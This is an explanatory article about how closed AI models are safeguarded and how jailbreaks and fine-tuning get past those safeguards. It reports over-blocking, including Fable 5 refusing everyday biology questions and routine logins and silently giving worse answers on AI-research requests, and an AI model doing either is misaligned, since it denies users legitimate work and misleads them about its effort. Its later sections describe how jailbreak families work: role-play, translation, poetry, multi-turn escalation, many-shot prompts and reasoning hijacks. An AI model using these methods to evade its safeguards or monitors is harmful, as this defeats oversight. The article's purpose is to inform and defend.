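# Safeguards in closed AI models, and how jailbreaks and fine-tuning get past them

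## The parts of a closed AI model and where its safeguards sit

A closed AI model is one that its developer keeps on its own servers and lets other people use only through an app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their most capable models this way. These models have abilities that their developers do not want to give to every user. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, states that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

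Companies respond with safeguards, which are any measures for stopping a model from giving harmful help. Some are built into the model, and others are separate software running around it. An attacker has to trick the separate software, but could remove the built-in safeguards if he got hold of the model.

### How a model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. A program picks one fragment, appends it and runs the function again, until the answer is complete. What the function computes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. The weights store the model's knowledge and its habits, including the habit of refusing certain requests.

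Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next fragment of a large body of text and the developer adjusts its weights slightly to make the correct fragment likelier. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, programming languages and a good deal of chemistry, biology and computer security. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the sources of its training data as public internet text, data from partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI also filters out some harmful material with classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that label content as allowed or not. Filtering has limits because much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a model trained on no text about software vulnerabilities would be bad at fixing them.

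A model that has only been pretrained has no policy on which requests to answer or refuse. If asked a dangerous question, it produces whatever its training text makes likely, which might be an answer, a forum argument or more questions.

The developer then turns the model into an assistant. Staff first train it on examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more frequent. The model learns to refuse through the same process. Developers include harmful requests among the tasks and give good grades for declining them. They also have to include harmless requests that sound alarming, or the model will learn to refuse those too. For the biology part of this training, OpenAI used a dataset of real user conversations, synthetic ones and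 mixtures of the two, built around threat scenarios.

Refusal training leaves most of the dangerous knowledge from pretraining in the model and adds a strong tendency not to reveal it. Because both are stored in the same weights, someone can get past the protection either by finding an input that doesn't trigger a refusal or by changing the weights.

### Who holds the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and train it further. Only the company has the weights of a closed model, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes its Kimi models this way, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also have open-weight models. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper, saying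 that some companies control your interaction with it and others offer one that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

Users may not notice whether a model is closed or downloadable, since a chat window looks the same either way. But a closed model runs on the company's machines, so the company can inspect, record or block any message or answer, or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic withdrew two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, after US export controls obliged it to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. Nobody can withdraw a model this way once thousands of people have downloaded it.

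### One request, layer by layer

A defender checking whether a software flaw is serious and an attacker planning a break-in might use identical words to ask a closed model for code that exploits the flaw. This section follows OpenAI's safeguards, which the company has described in more detail than other developers have described theirs, and compares them with Anthropic's.

Each request comes from an account, and the company can apply different rules to different accounts before the model produces any output. At this point it can consider login details, past behaviour, and any proof of identity or employer the person has supplied. On tasks that called for a demonstration exploit in OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, Astra completed 2.4% under its ordinary settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access level for verified defenders. Some restrictions remain even with that access, and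 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary hacking requests. For accounts it judges to be higher risk, OpenAI switches on a stricter refusal boundary, which it trained into the model for this purpose and which rules out most dual-use security help.

On the API, the account check is less precise, because one account may belong to a business with thousands of customers. OpenAI lets such businesses attach a safety identifier to each request, so it can act against one misbehaving end user without cutting off the whole product.

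The next safeguard screens the request. A fast classifier checks only whether the conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Most traffic concerns neither and goes through. OpenAI sends the rest to a slower, more careful model, which it calls a safety reasoner. Anthropic's classifiers can block a request outright at this point. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 block something, an older Claude model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The weakness of request screening is that it relies on the text of the conversation, where a false statement of purpose looks just like a true one.

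The model itself then helps, helps in part or refuses. Its input is the whole conversation, including the user's messages, any instructions from the app's developer, and any documents or web pages added along the way. It generally has no access to the account's history unless the company supplies it. OpenAI tests this layer with the surrounding protections switched off. On a set of hostile cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, but Astra still let through about one prompt in twelve.

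If the model does start to answer, the company can check the text while the model is writing and interrupt it, because the user receives only a few words at a time. For its higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which read the intermediate numbers the model computes as it produces each word. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and has to train a new set for every model because the patterns differ. The safety reasoner also works at this stage. It compares the response with a written list of threat types and blocks whatever falls in the high-risk part. Screening the answer has an advantage over screening the request, because an attacker can disguise the request but still needs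 the answer to contain the useful information.

The last layer works after a conversation ends and can examine an account's conversations over days or weeks, which the real-time checks can't do. The threats OpenAI plans for include attackers who break an attack into harmless-looking pieces and request each in a separate session, or who split the work across several accounts. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, automated systems, and sometimes a person, look at it more closely. OpenAI may then add monitoring, tighten the account's settings, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account.

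Conversations can be reviewed later only if somebody has kept them, and business customers often don't want the AI company to do so. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, in June 2026 the company began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, even for organisations whose earlier terms had allowed zero retention. The policy was unpopular. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the company is now rolling out a system under which business customers store the 30 days of data on their own servers. Anthropic's software periodically checks for signs of attacks and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot read the data behind the alert, which protects customers' privacy but limits what the company can learn from a review.

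### Model-level and system-level safeguards

The model's own refusals are the only purely model-level safeguard on that route, meaning protection that training has put into the weights. The stricter boundary for risky accounts is a mixed case because it is a trained behaviour that the company's systems switch on from outside. The rest are system-level safeguards: the account check, the classifiers on requests and answers, the activation classifiers, and the later review of accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes a similar division, listing trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption".

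According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which comes with strict limits on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, Help Net Security reports. Fable 5.2 therefore has the same ability in its weights, and its safeguards keep users from the riskier uses of it.

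System-level safeguards work only when the company hosts the model and its software controls users' access to the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model could run a classifier alongside it, but would be restricting their own use. The trained refusals are stored in the weights, but the new owner can train them away, so a model loses most of its protection when its weights are released. Theft would have the same effect. OpenAI therefore counts the security of the weights among Astra's protections, including encryption of saved copies, tight access controls and monitoring for attempts to smuggle the weights out.

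### Two ways past the safeguards, and a different problem

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is a user who controls only the words or images that go into the model. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one. To succeed against a closed model, a prompt has to get past the model's trained refusal and the classifiers that check its input and output.

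Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, is the other way past the safeguards. Several companies sell this as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version of the model on them, which the customer uses through the API. The weights stay on the company's servers, but the customer's examples influence them, and the model's tendency to refuse is stored in those weights. Badly chosen examples can weaken that tendency, sometimes without the customer intending it.

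People often confuse jailbreaks, in which a user works against the company's rules, with prompt injection, in which a third party works against the user by planting instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a résumé telling any AI system to rate it highly, which could mislead a recruiter who asks a model for an assessment. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one run of text. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions.

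### Why companies use several layers

No company claims that any one of these protections is enough on its own. Anthropic writes that each of Fable 5's safety mechanisms "alone does not provide perfect defense", and that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. OpenAI thinks any model built on deep learning will likely have some universal jailbreaks. Both companies therefore rely on defence in depth, stacking imperfect barriers so that an attacker has to beat all of them.

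A rough calculation shows how much a second safeguard can help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the hostile cybersecurity prompts mentioned above, so 41% got past the model. In a separate test, OpenAI found that its monitors caught 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases and missed 19.4%. If the two kinds of miss were independent, about 8% of attempts (0.41 × 0.194) would get past both. The tests used different prompts, so this figure is only an illustration. Independence is also a generous assumption, because a disguise that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too. For this reason, OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

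Even an 8% success rate would leave a model poorly protected if attackers could try without limit, because ten independent attempts would succeed at least once more than half the time. The account layer discourages repeated attempts, since each blocked one leaves a record that can count towards a ban. Serious harm also tends to require many successes in a row. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would have to do more work and get less useful help.

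That argument assumes that tricks don't carry over from one exchange to the next, but universal jailbreaks do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before the model's release and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policies and live feedback on the classifiers' labels. OpenAI worked to fix each vulnerability the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find more like them.

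## Deciding what to block and how cautiously

Before a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, or a classifier to catch them, it must decide which requests count as harmful. It usually starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, what holds them back today, and what kind of help would change that. It must then decide how clearly harmless a request has to look before the system lets it through. This second decision affects far more people, since most users who ask about viruses or software flaws have ordinary reasons.

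### Who the safeguards are meant to stop

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 treats biology and cybersecurity separately. In biology, OpenAI worries most about a novice who wants to make and release a known biological or chemical agent. It also plans for an expert who would use the model to create or modify a known threat more easily. OpenAI worked with outside experts to map the stages of acquiring or altering a known respiratory virus and see where a model's help would matter most. It expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting at many of those stages, and so would keep returning with dual-use questions. The safeguards therefore focus more on persistent probing than on a single bad answer getting past one layer.

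OpenAI has also started to prepare for models that could help an expert develop a new kind of biological threat, or do the engineering without a person. It wrote four such scenarios and has shown them to selected outside experts but not to the public, because the details might help an attacker. When testers attempted six stand-in tasks based on the scenarios, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts.

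OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model centres on three disasters: a break-in to the control systems of industrial plants, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself from machine to machine, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. The attackers OpenAI has in mind are mid-tier states, cyber terrorists and criminal groups that lack some of the skill, staff, hardware and money to carry out such an operation without getting caught. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 would not necessarily remove those obstacles, especially against well-defended targets. It also worried that less skilled people would use the model to attack many poorly defended systems at once.

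These threat models explain some rules that otherwise look odd. OpenAI lets ordinary users ask for help when they are looking for flaws in code themselves, but prohibits long automated searches for flaws and chains of exploits against other people's live systems. Both kinds of work involve finding vulnerabilities, and they differ mostly in scale and in how much the model does alone.

OpenAI's judgment about obstacles held only until September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own. An attacker with unrestricted access to that model would need much less skill, so preventing attacks depends more on the safeguards.

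### Why the length of an attack matters

OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, which helps explain why it can tolerate imperfect safeguards. If each request independently has a probability *p* of getting through, the chance that *n* requests all get through is *pⁿ*. With a safeguard that stops only one request in ten, *p* is 0.9, and the chance that fifty requests in a row succeed is about 0.5%. For a hundred requests it is about 0.003%. An attacker who had to start over after every block would need 194 attempts on average to finish the fifty-request attack, and about 38,000 to finish the longer one. OpenAI describes this as the attacker's costs rising exponentially.

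The argument is weaker if the attacker can reword a blocked request and carry on instead of starting over, because he then needs only about 56 requests to get 50 successes. The argument therefore depends on the threat of an account ban to make each block a setback.

The independence assumption matters even more, and a universal jailbreak violates it. An attacker who uses the same technique on every request exploits the same weakness each time, so if it works on the first request, it will probably work on the fiftieth. In the extreme case, the technique works on either every request or none, so a 90% chance that it works means a 90% chance of completing the whole attack, rather than 0.5%. Real cases fall somewhere in between, because a classifier might catch one phrasing and miss another.

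A good universal jailbreak also lets the attacker avoid the drop in quality that comes from devising a new trick for every step. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for such jailbreaks, and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which the model may take hundreds of actions. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbroken model still solved 10.0%. If each action had independently had a one-in-ten chance of being stopped, it would have solved almost none of the long tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and the success rate for that attack fell to zero, though the UK AI Security Institute's testers kept finding other attacks that worked.

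### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Soon after Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of the requests its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, sorted into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a security tester breaks into a client's systems with permission | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
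| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging code | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because such help benefits attackers far more than defenders. In the second group, the same action can be a crime or legitimate professional work, depending on who does it and who authorised it. The conversation alone doesn't show which it is, so Fable 5 refuses professional testers as well as criminals.

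Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models could find them, since defenders benefit from fixing the flaws and attackers could find them anyway. It wants to block searches for flaws that only its own model, or a top human expert, would be likely to find. A request that is high-risk today may therefore become low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

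### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, letting through only those that look very clearly safe. The company calls this practice a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more innocent ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. An attacker who finds a phrasing that moves the boundary slightly first gets answers to harmless requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution, and may get no further. In June 2026, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 so far had been minor ones of this kind. The margin does little against a universal jailbreak, however.

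OpenAI's biology tests show the same trade-off in the model's own refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 30.4% of harmless biology questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1%. Between the same two models, the share of unsafe answers to the most severe harmful requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. A better-trained model can improve on both counts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

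### What over-blocking costs

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at its launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, but some users fared worse than this average suggests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions such as what a lab result means. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic was working to reduce such false alarms but would keep its aggressive overall approach.

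A user whose request is blocked usually gets an answer from a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the system reruns the request on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch, and uses Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a passage in an attached document can cause a switch even if the user's question was harmless. OpenAI similarly lets users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

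The weaker model is probably good enough for someone asking about a blood test, but people whose work needs the best model lose more. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other leading models. On Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic also charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including biology requests, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive.

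Over-blocking can also interrupt work that has little to do with security. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes Fable 5.1 treating a simple request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk and diverting it, although Fable itself had set up the cloud account. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

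Security investigators need to show a model the attacker's code and commands, which makes their requests look a lot like attacks. Anthropic classes incident response and malware analysis as benign, but a filter may not recognise them. When closed models refused to help with an investigation by the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, the team turned to open-weight models. The refusals delayed the defenders, and the closed-model companies lost any chance to see what their tools were being used for.

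Anthropic received the most criticism for a limit that users couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to a passage in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the model would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development. A researcher building a new model could get worse help without knowing it, and might blame a failed experiment on their own idea. Hiding the limit gives attackers less feedback on what triggers the safeguards, but it also means that honest users can't trust a poor answer to be the model's best effort. After the backlash, Anthropic replaced the silent downgrade with the same visible fallback it uses for biology and cybersecurity.

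### The case for caution and the case against it

Anthropic bases its case on how much harm could result. It says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a weapons developer help unavailable anywhere else. Good and bad uses are also hard to tell apart in biology. Scientists must grow a live pathogen to make a live vaccine, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker would present the work as such research, so a filter that blocked only requests with signs of bad intent would mostly catch careless people.

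Anthropic also argues that the broad filter got Fable 5 to the public sooner. Instead of holding the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier, it blocked nearly all of biology and let people outside biology use the model in the meantime. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts.

Recent tests have strengthened the argument for caution in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, obtained the administrator's encrypted password in all 12 attempts on a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had spent five months building. The fastest run took about five hours and cost about $50, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The simulation had no security staff watching for intruders, which made the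 task easier than a real attack, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better protected than many real company networks.

Critics can reply that blocking burdens the wrong people. A determined attacker will look for a jailbreak or use several accounts, while a nurse or a junior programmer will accept the weaker answer. Blocking also takes tools from defenders. Security experts usually hold that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. OpenAI itself concluded in July that broad access to dual-use cyber abilities was a net benefit, because its models were better at fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It warned that this advantage might shrink as models improved.

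Much of the disagreement depends on whether a person could get the same help elsewhere. If an open-weight model can do the job, blocking the request annoys the user and barely slows an attacker. If only the newest model can do it, the block might prevent real harm, but it also leaves legitimate experts with no alternative. Caution is therefore easiest to defend for a small set of advanced abilities, particularly in biology, where a mistake could kill many people and a software patch can't undo it, and much harder to defend for debugging, health questions and routine security work. Companies try to help the experts who lose most through vetted access, which gives identified professionals looser limits.

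### Where the settings stand now

Anthropic has relaxed its filters since June. In August it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks came from an imprecise classifier, and removing them did not reduce safety.

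Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing, and most biology research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advises teams whose legitimate work suffers to apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic also held back the model's progress during training in areas of AI research such as designing better language models, so Fable 5.2 is only about as good at them as the cheaper Opus 5.5. Because the model never learned the withheld abilities, jailbreaks can't unlock them, and honest researchers can't get them by applying for access.

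OpenAI tightened its limits as its models became more capable. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, it would do defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI warned at the time that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The public version of its current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has stricter limits than the version the UK institute tested, and users need separate verification for its cybersecurity functions, UNIAN reports. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the model became less resistant to jailbreaks.

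## Training the model to refuse, and why some prompts get past it

Once a company has decided which requests to block, it trains the model to refuse them. It can only train on a limited set of requests and hope that the right behaviour carries over to the millions the model has never seen. Developers have become much better at this since 2023, but people still find prompts that get through, and researchers have a fairly good idea why.

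### How developers train refusal

Developers typically show a model thousands of requests that it should refuse, and it learns to recognise others like them, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review in 2026.

Companies then refine the behaviour with feedback. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. People can't read enough answers to train a large model directly, so companies train a second model to predict people's choices and use its predictions to grade the first model's answers.

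An AI system can also supply much of the feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human judgments about harm with a short list of written principles. Their model drafted an answer to a harmful request, criticised the draft against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness. This made the policy easier to change, because the company could edit the list and generate new feedback without hiring people to rate everything again.

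Leading models now also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use this step to make the model apply the policy to each request. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave a model the relevant safety rules and collected reasoning in which it applied them to particular requests. They then trained on that reasoning with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model had to learn their content. During reinforcement learning, a separate model with access to the rules graded the answers. OpenAI still trains its models to reason about its policies and says this makes them better at resisting attempts to get around the rules.

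A model that can reason about a rule may be better at recognizing that an oddly worded request falls under it than a model that has to infer the rule from examples. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) offers some support for this idea. In xAI's tests, warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced their success rate, which the company attributed to the model's ability to reason through the policy. The reasoning also made refusals more precise, so the model turned down only requests with a clear intent to cause harm, which helps honest users but gives attackers a reason to hide their intent.

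Developers also train models on attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which learned to find new ways past a model by competing against it over many rounds. OpenAI uses such attackers to generate training examples for its own models, and credits this training for much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. It also retests each new model against the jailbreaks found in earlier testing, since later training might make them work again.

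A company can only train against attacks it knows about or can generate. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it private so that the company won't block it before they have used it. Automated attackers can help by finding the same weakness independently, if their search covers it.

### Partial answers in place of flat refusals

For a long time, models were trained either to answer or to refuse, which required them to judge what the user intended. This works badly for dual-use subjects, because the model can't check who is asking. With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a training method that grades the content of the answer instead. It rewards the model for being as helpful as it can without breaking the policy. Many dual-use questions have a useful answer that stays general, so someone who asks how a type of malware spreads can get an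 explanation without working code.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an older model trained to refuse in the traditional way, and found GPT-5 safer, especially on dual-use prompts. It got similar results in controlled experiments that changed only the training method.

Safe-completions make lying to the model less useful. An attacker gains little by claiming to be a professor if the model would give a stranger the same general answer. The harder problem is deciding how much detail is too much, because a reader can combine several general answers, and a method that the model explains on a harmless example may work just as well on a dangerous one.

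The approach has also changed what OpenAI measures. Its main score for Astra on difficult conversations is the share of responses and actions that its policies allow, whether or not the model refused. The score includes actions because Astra can operate software on a user's behalf, so it could do something harmful and still refuse in its final message.

### Two causes of failure

In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two explanations that people in the field still use.

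"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" describes competing objectives as one reason jailbreaks work. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions, and being safe. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak sets up a situation where refusing would mean breaking an instruction or writing something that fits badly with the preceding text. Whether the model refuses then depends on which tendency is stronger, and companies have trained models heavily to follow instructions because that makes the product useful.

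The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, which includes rare languages, codes and unusual formats. If the model understands a form of request that safety training didn't cover, it can help with requests in that form but may not refuse the harmful ones.

Wei and his co-authors used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models. The attacks succeeded on every request in a set from the companies' own red-teaming material, which the companies had presumably trained the models to refuse. Attacks that combined the two ideas did especially well.

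"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that making models larger will not solve the problem of jailbreaks. Some attacks that relied on encoded text worked on GPT-4 but failed on the weaker GPT-3.5, which couldn't decode the message. On this account, every new ability allows new forms of request that safety training has to cover. The paper concludes that a model's safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model itself, and that a simple filter guarding a much more capable model would always miss some attacks.

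That paper is more than three years old, and the models it tested are long obsolete. Training a model to reason about the policy partly addresses mismatched generalization, because a model that can decode a message may also be able to recognize a harmful request in it. Automated attackers widen the range of forms that safety training covers. Still, the poetry study described below got past the safeguards of dozens of newer models just by changing the literary style of the requests, so safety training covers more forms than it did but still misses some.

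### Why the first few words matter so much

A later finding explains why refusals could be so reliable in normal use and so easy to disrupt. A model generates each word based on the words before it, so an answer that opens with an apology will most likely continue as a refusal. Training can therefore make a model look very safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that safety training had mainly affected the first few words of answers in the open-weight models they studied. They took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had received no safety training and started its answers with the opening words of a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from about 69% to about 2%, with no change to the weights. When they instead gave the safety-trained version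 the start of a harmful answer, it completed the answer roughly half the time.

The researchers also tried training the model on answers that start out harmful and then break off into a refusal, which taught it to stop at any point in an answer. The same attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time. The training also helped against some other attacks, which suggests that they exploited the same weakness.

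A company that runs a closed model can block the most direct attack by not letting users write the start of the model's answer. An attacker can still word a prompt so that the model is likely to begin its answer cooperatively. In a model that reasons first, part of the decision whether to refuse happens in the chain of thought instead of the opening words of the answer, and longer and stranger text there may influence it.

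### The main families of jailbreak

The names attackers give their techniques don't help much in understanding them. It is more useful for defenders to group jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit, because a fix for one technique may also protect against others that exploit the same weakness. Many real attacks combine several techniques.

Some jailbreaks give the model a character to play, or describe a setting in which the forbidden answer would be appropriate, such as fiction, research or a training exercise. This is the clearest case of competing objectives, since the model has learned to go along with a user's setup. Wei and his co-authors found that a popular role-play prompt got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 75% of their test requests and from Claude v1.3 on none. Anthropic had apparently trained against that style, but other methods still defeated Claude. More recent cases rely more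 on a believable purpose than on a fictional character. Researchers at the security firm LayerX said in spring 2026 that they could get Claude to attack a computer network by falsely describing the work as an authorised test, according to The Spokesman-Review. A team at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to produce a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party, with visuals and hashtags, by presenting it as a simulation. These jailbreaks are hard to fix because real testers and researchers describe their work in the same way.

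Other jailbreaks change the form of a request but keep its meaning. They exploit mismatched generalization, in which the model still understands what the user wants but the text no longer resembles the requests it learned to refuse. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little text online. When they tried several such languages for each request, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests, against less than 1% in English. OpenAI and others have since given safety training in many more languages, but changes of style can also get past it. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2026 that researchers in Italy had used poetic language to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems. In the first published version of that study, which covered 25 models, hand-written poems drew unsafe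 answers 62% of the time on average. Smaller models often resisted better than larger ones, possibly because they failed to understand the metaphors, which fits the argument that greater ability creates the mismatch. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that poetry was only one example and that nearly any change of style could work.

A third approach escalates gradually over a conversation. Each message differs only slightly from the one before and makes the next look more normal, and the model tries to stay consistent with its own earlier answers. Kumari, in *Explained*, a 2026 guide for the newspaper Business Standard, describes a Microsoft technique called Crescendo, which could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Cisco, the networking company, tested the leading commercial models with multi-turn conversations in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine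 reports that every one of them was vulnerable to some degree. Cisco's researchers changed roles, used ambiguous context and reworded requests after a refusal. They argued that companies which test with single prompts get misleadingly good results, because real attackers don't stop after one try.

Cisco also found that xAI's Grok became much more vulnerable with its reasoning mode switched on, whereas xAI found that reasoning helped its model resist jailbreaks. Both findings can be true, because xAI tested the model with an explicit warning about jailbreaks to reason about. Without such a warning, a model may use its reasoning to find a way to satisfy the user. Reasoning helps safety only when training or instructions direct the model to reason about the policy.

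Models pick up patterns from their prompts, and attackers can exploit this with very long inputs. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested prompts containing many fabricated exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. A few such exchanges had no effect, but a few hundred often worked. The effect followed a power law. The model's resistance, measured as the negative logarithm of the harmful answer's probability, fell roughly in proportion to *n*<sup>−α</sup>, where *n* is the number of exchanges and α is a positive constant. Ordinary safety training raised the starting level of resistance but left α about the same, so an attacker could still succeed with a longer prompt. Models became vulnerable to this attack when companies began to accept inputs as long as a novel. Anthropic got much better results by checking and modifying the prompt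 before it reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Jianli Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that a long stretch of harmless reasoning also weakened the internal signal that normally leads a model to refuse. Their attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on four 2025 reasoning models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. This may help explain the Grok result, though Cisco used a different method.

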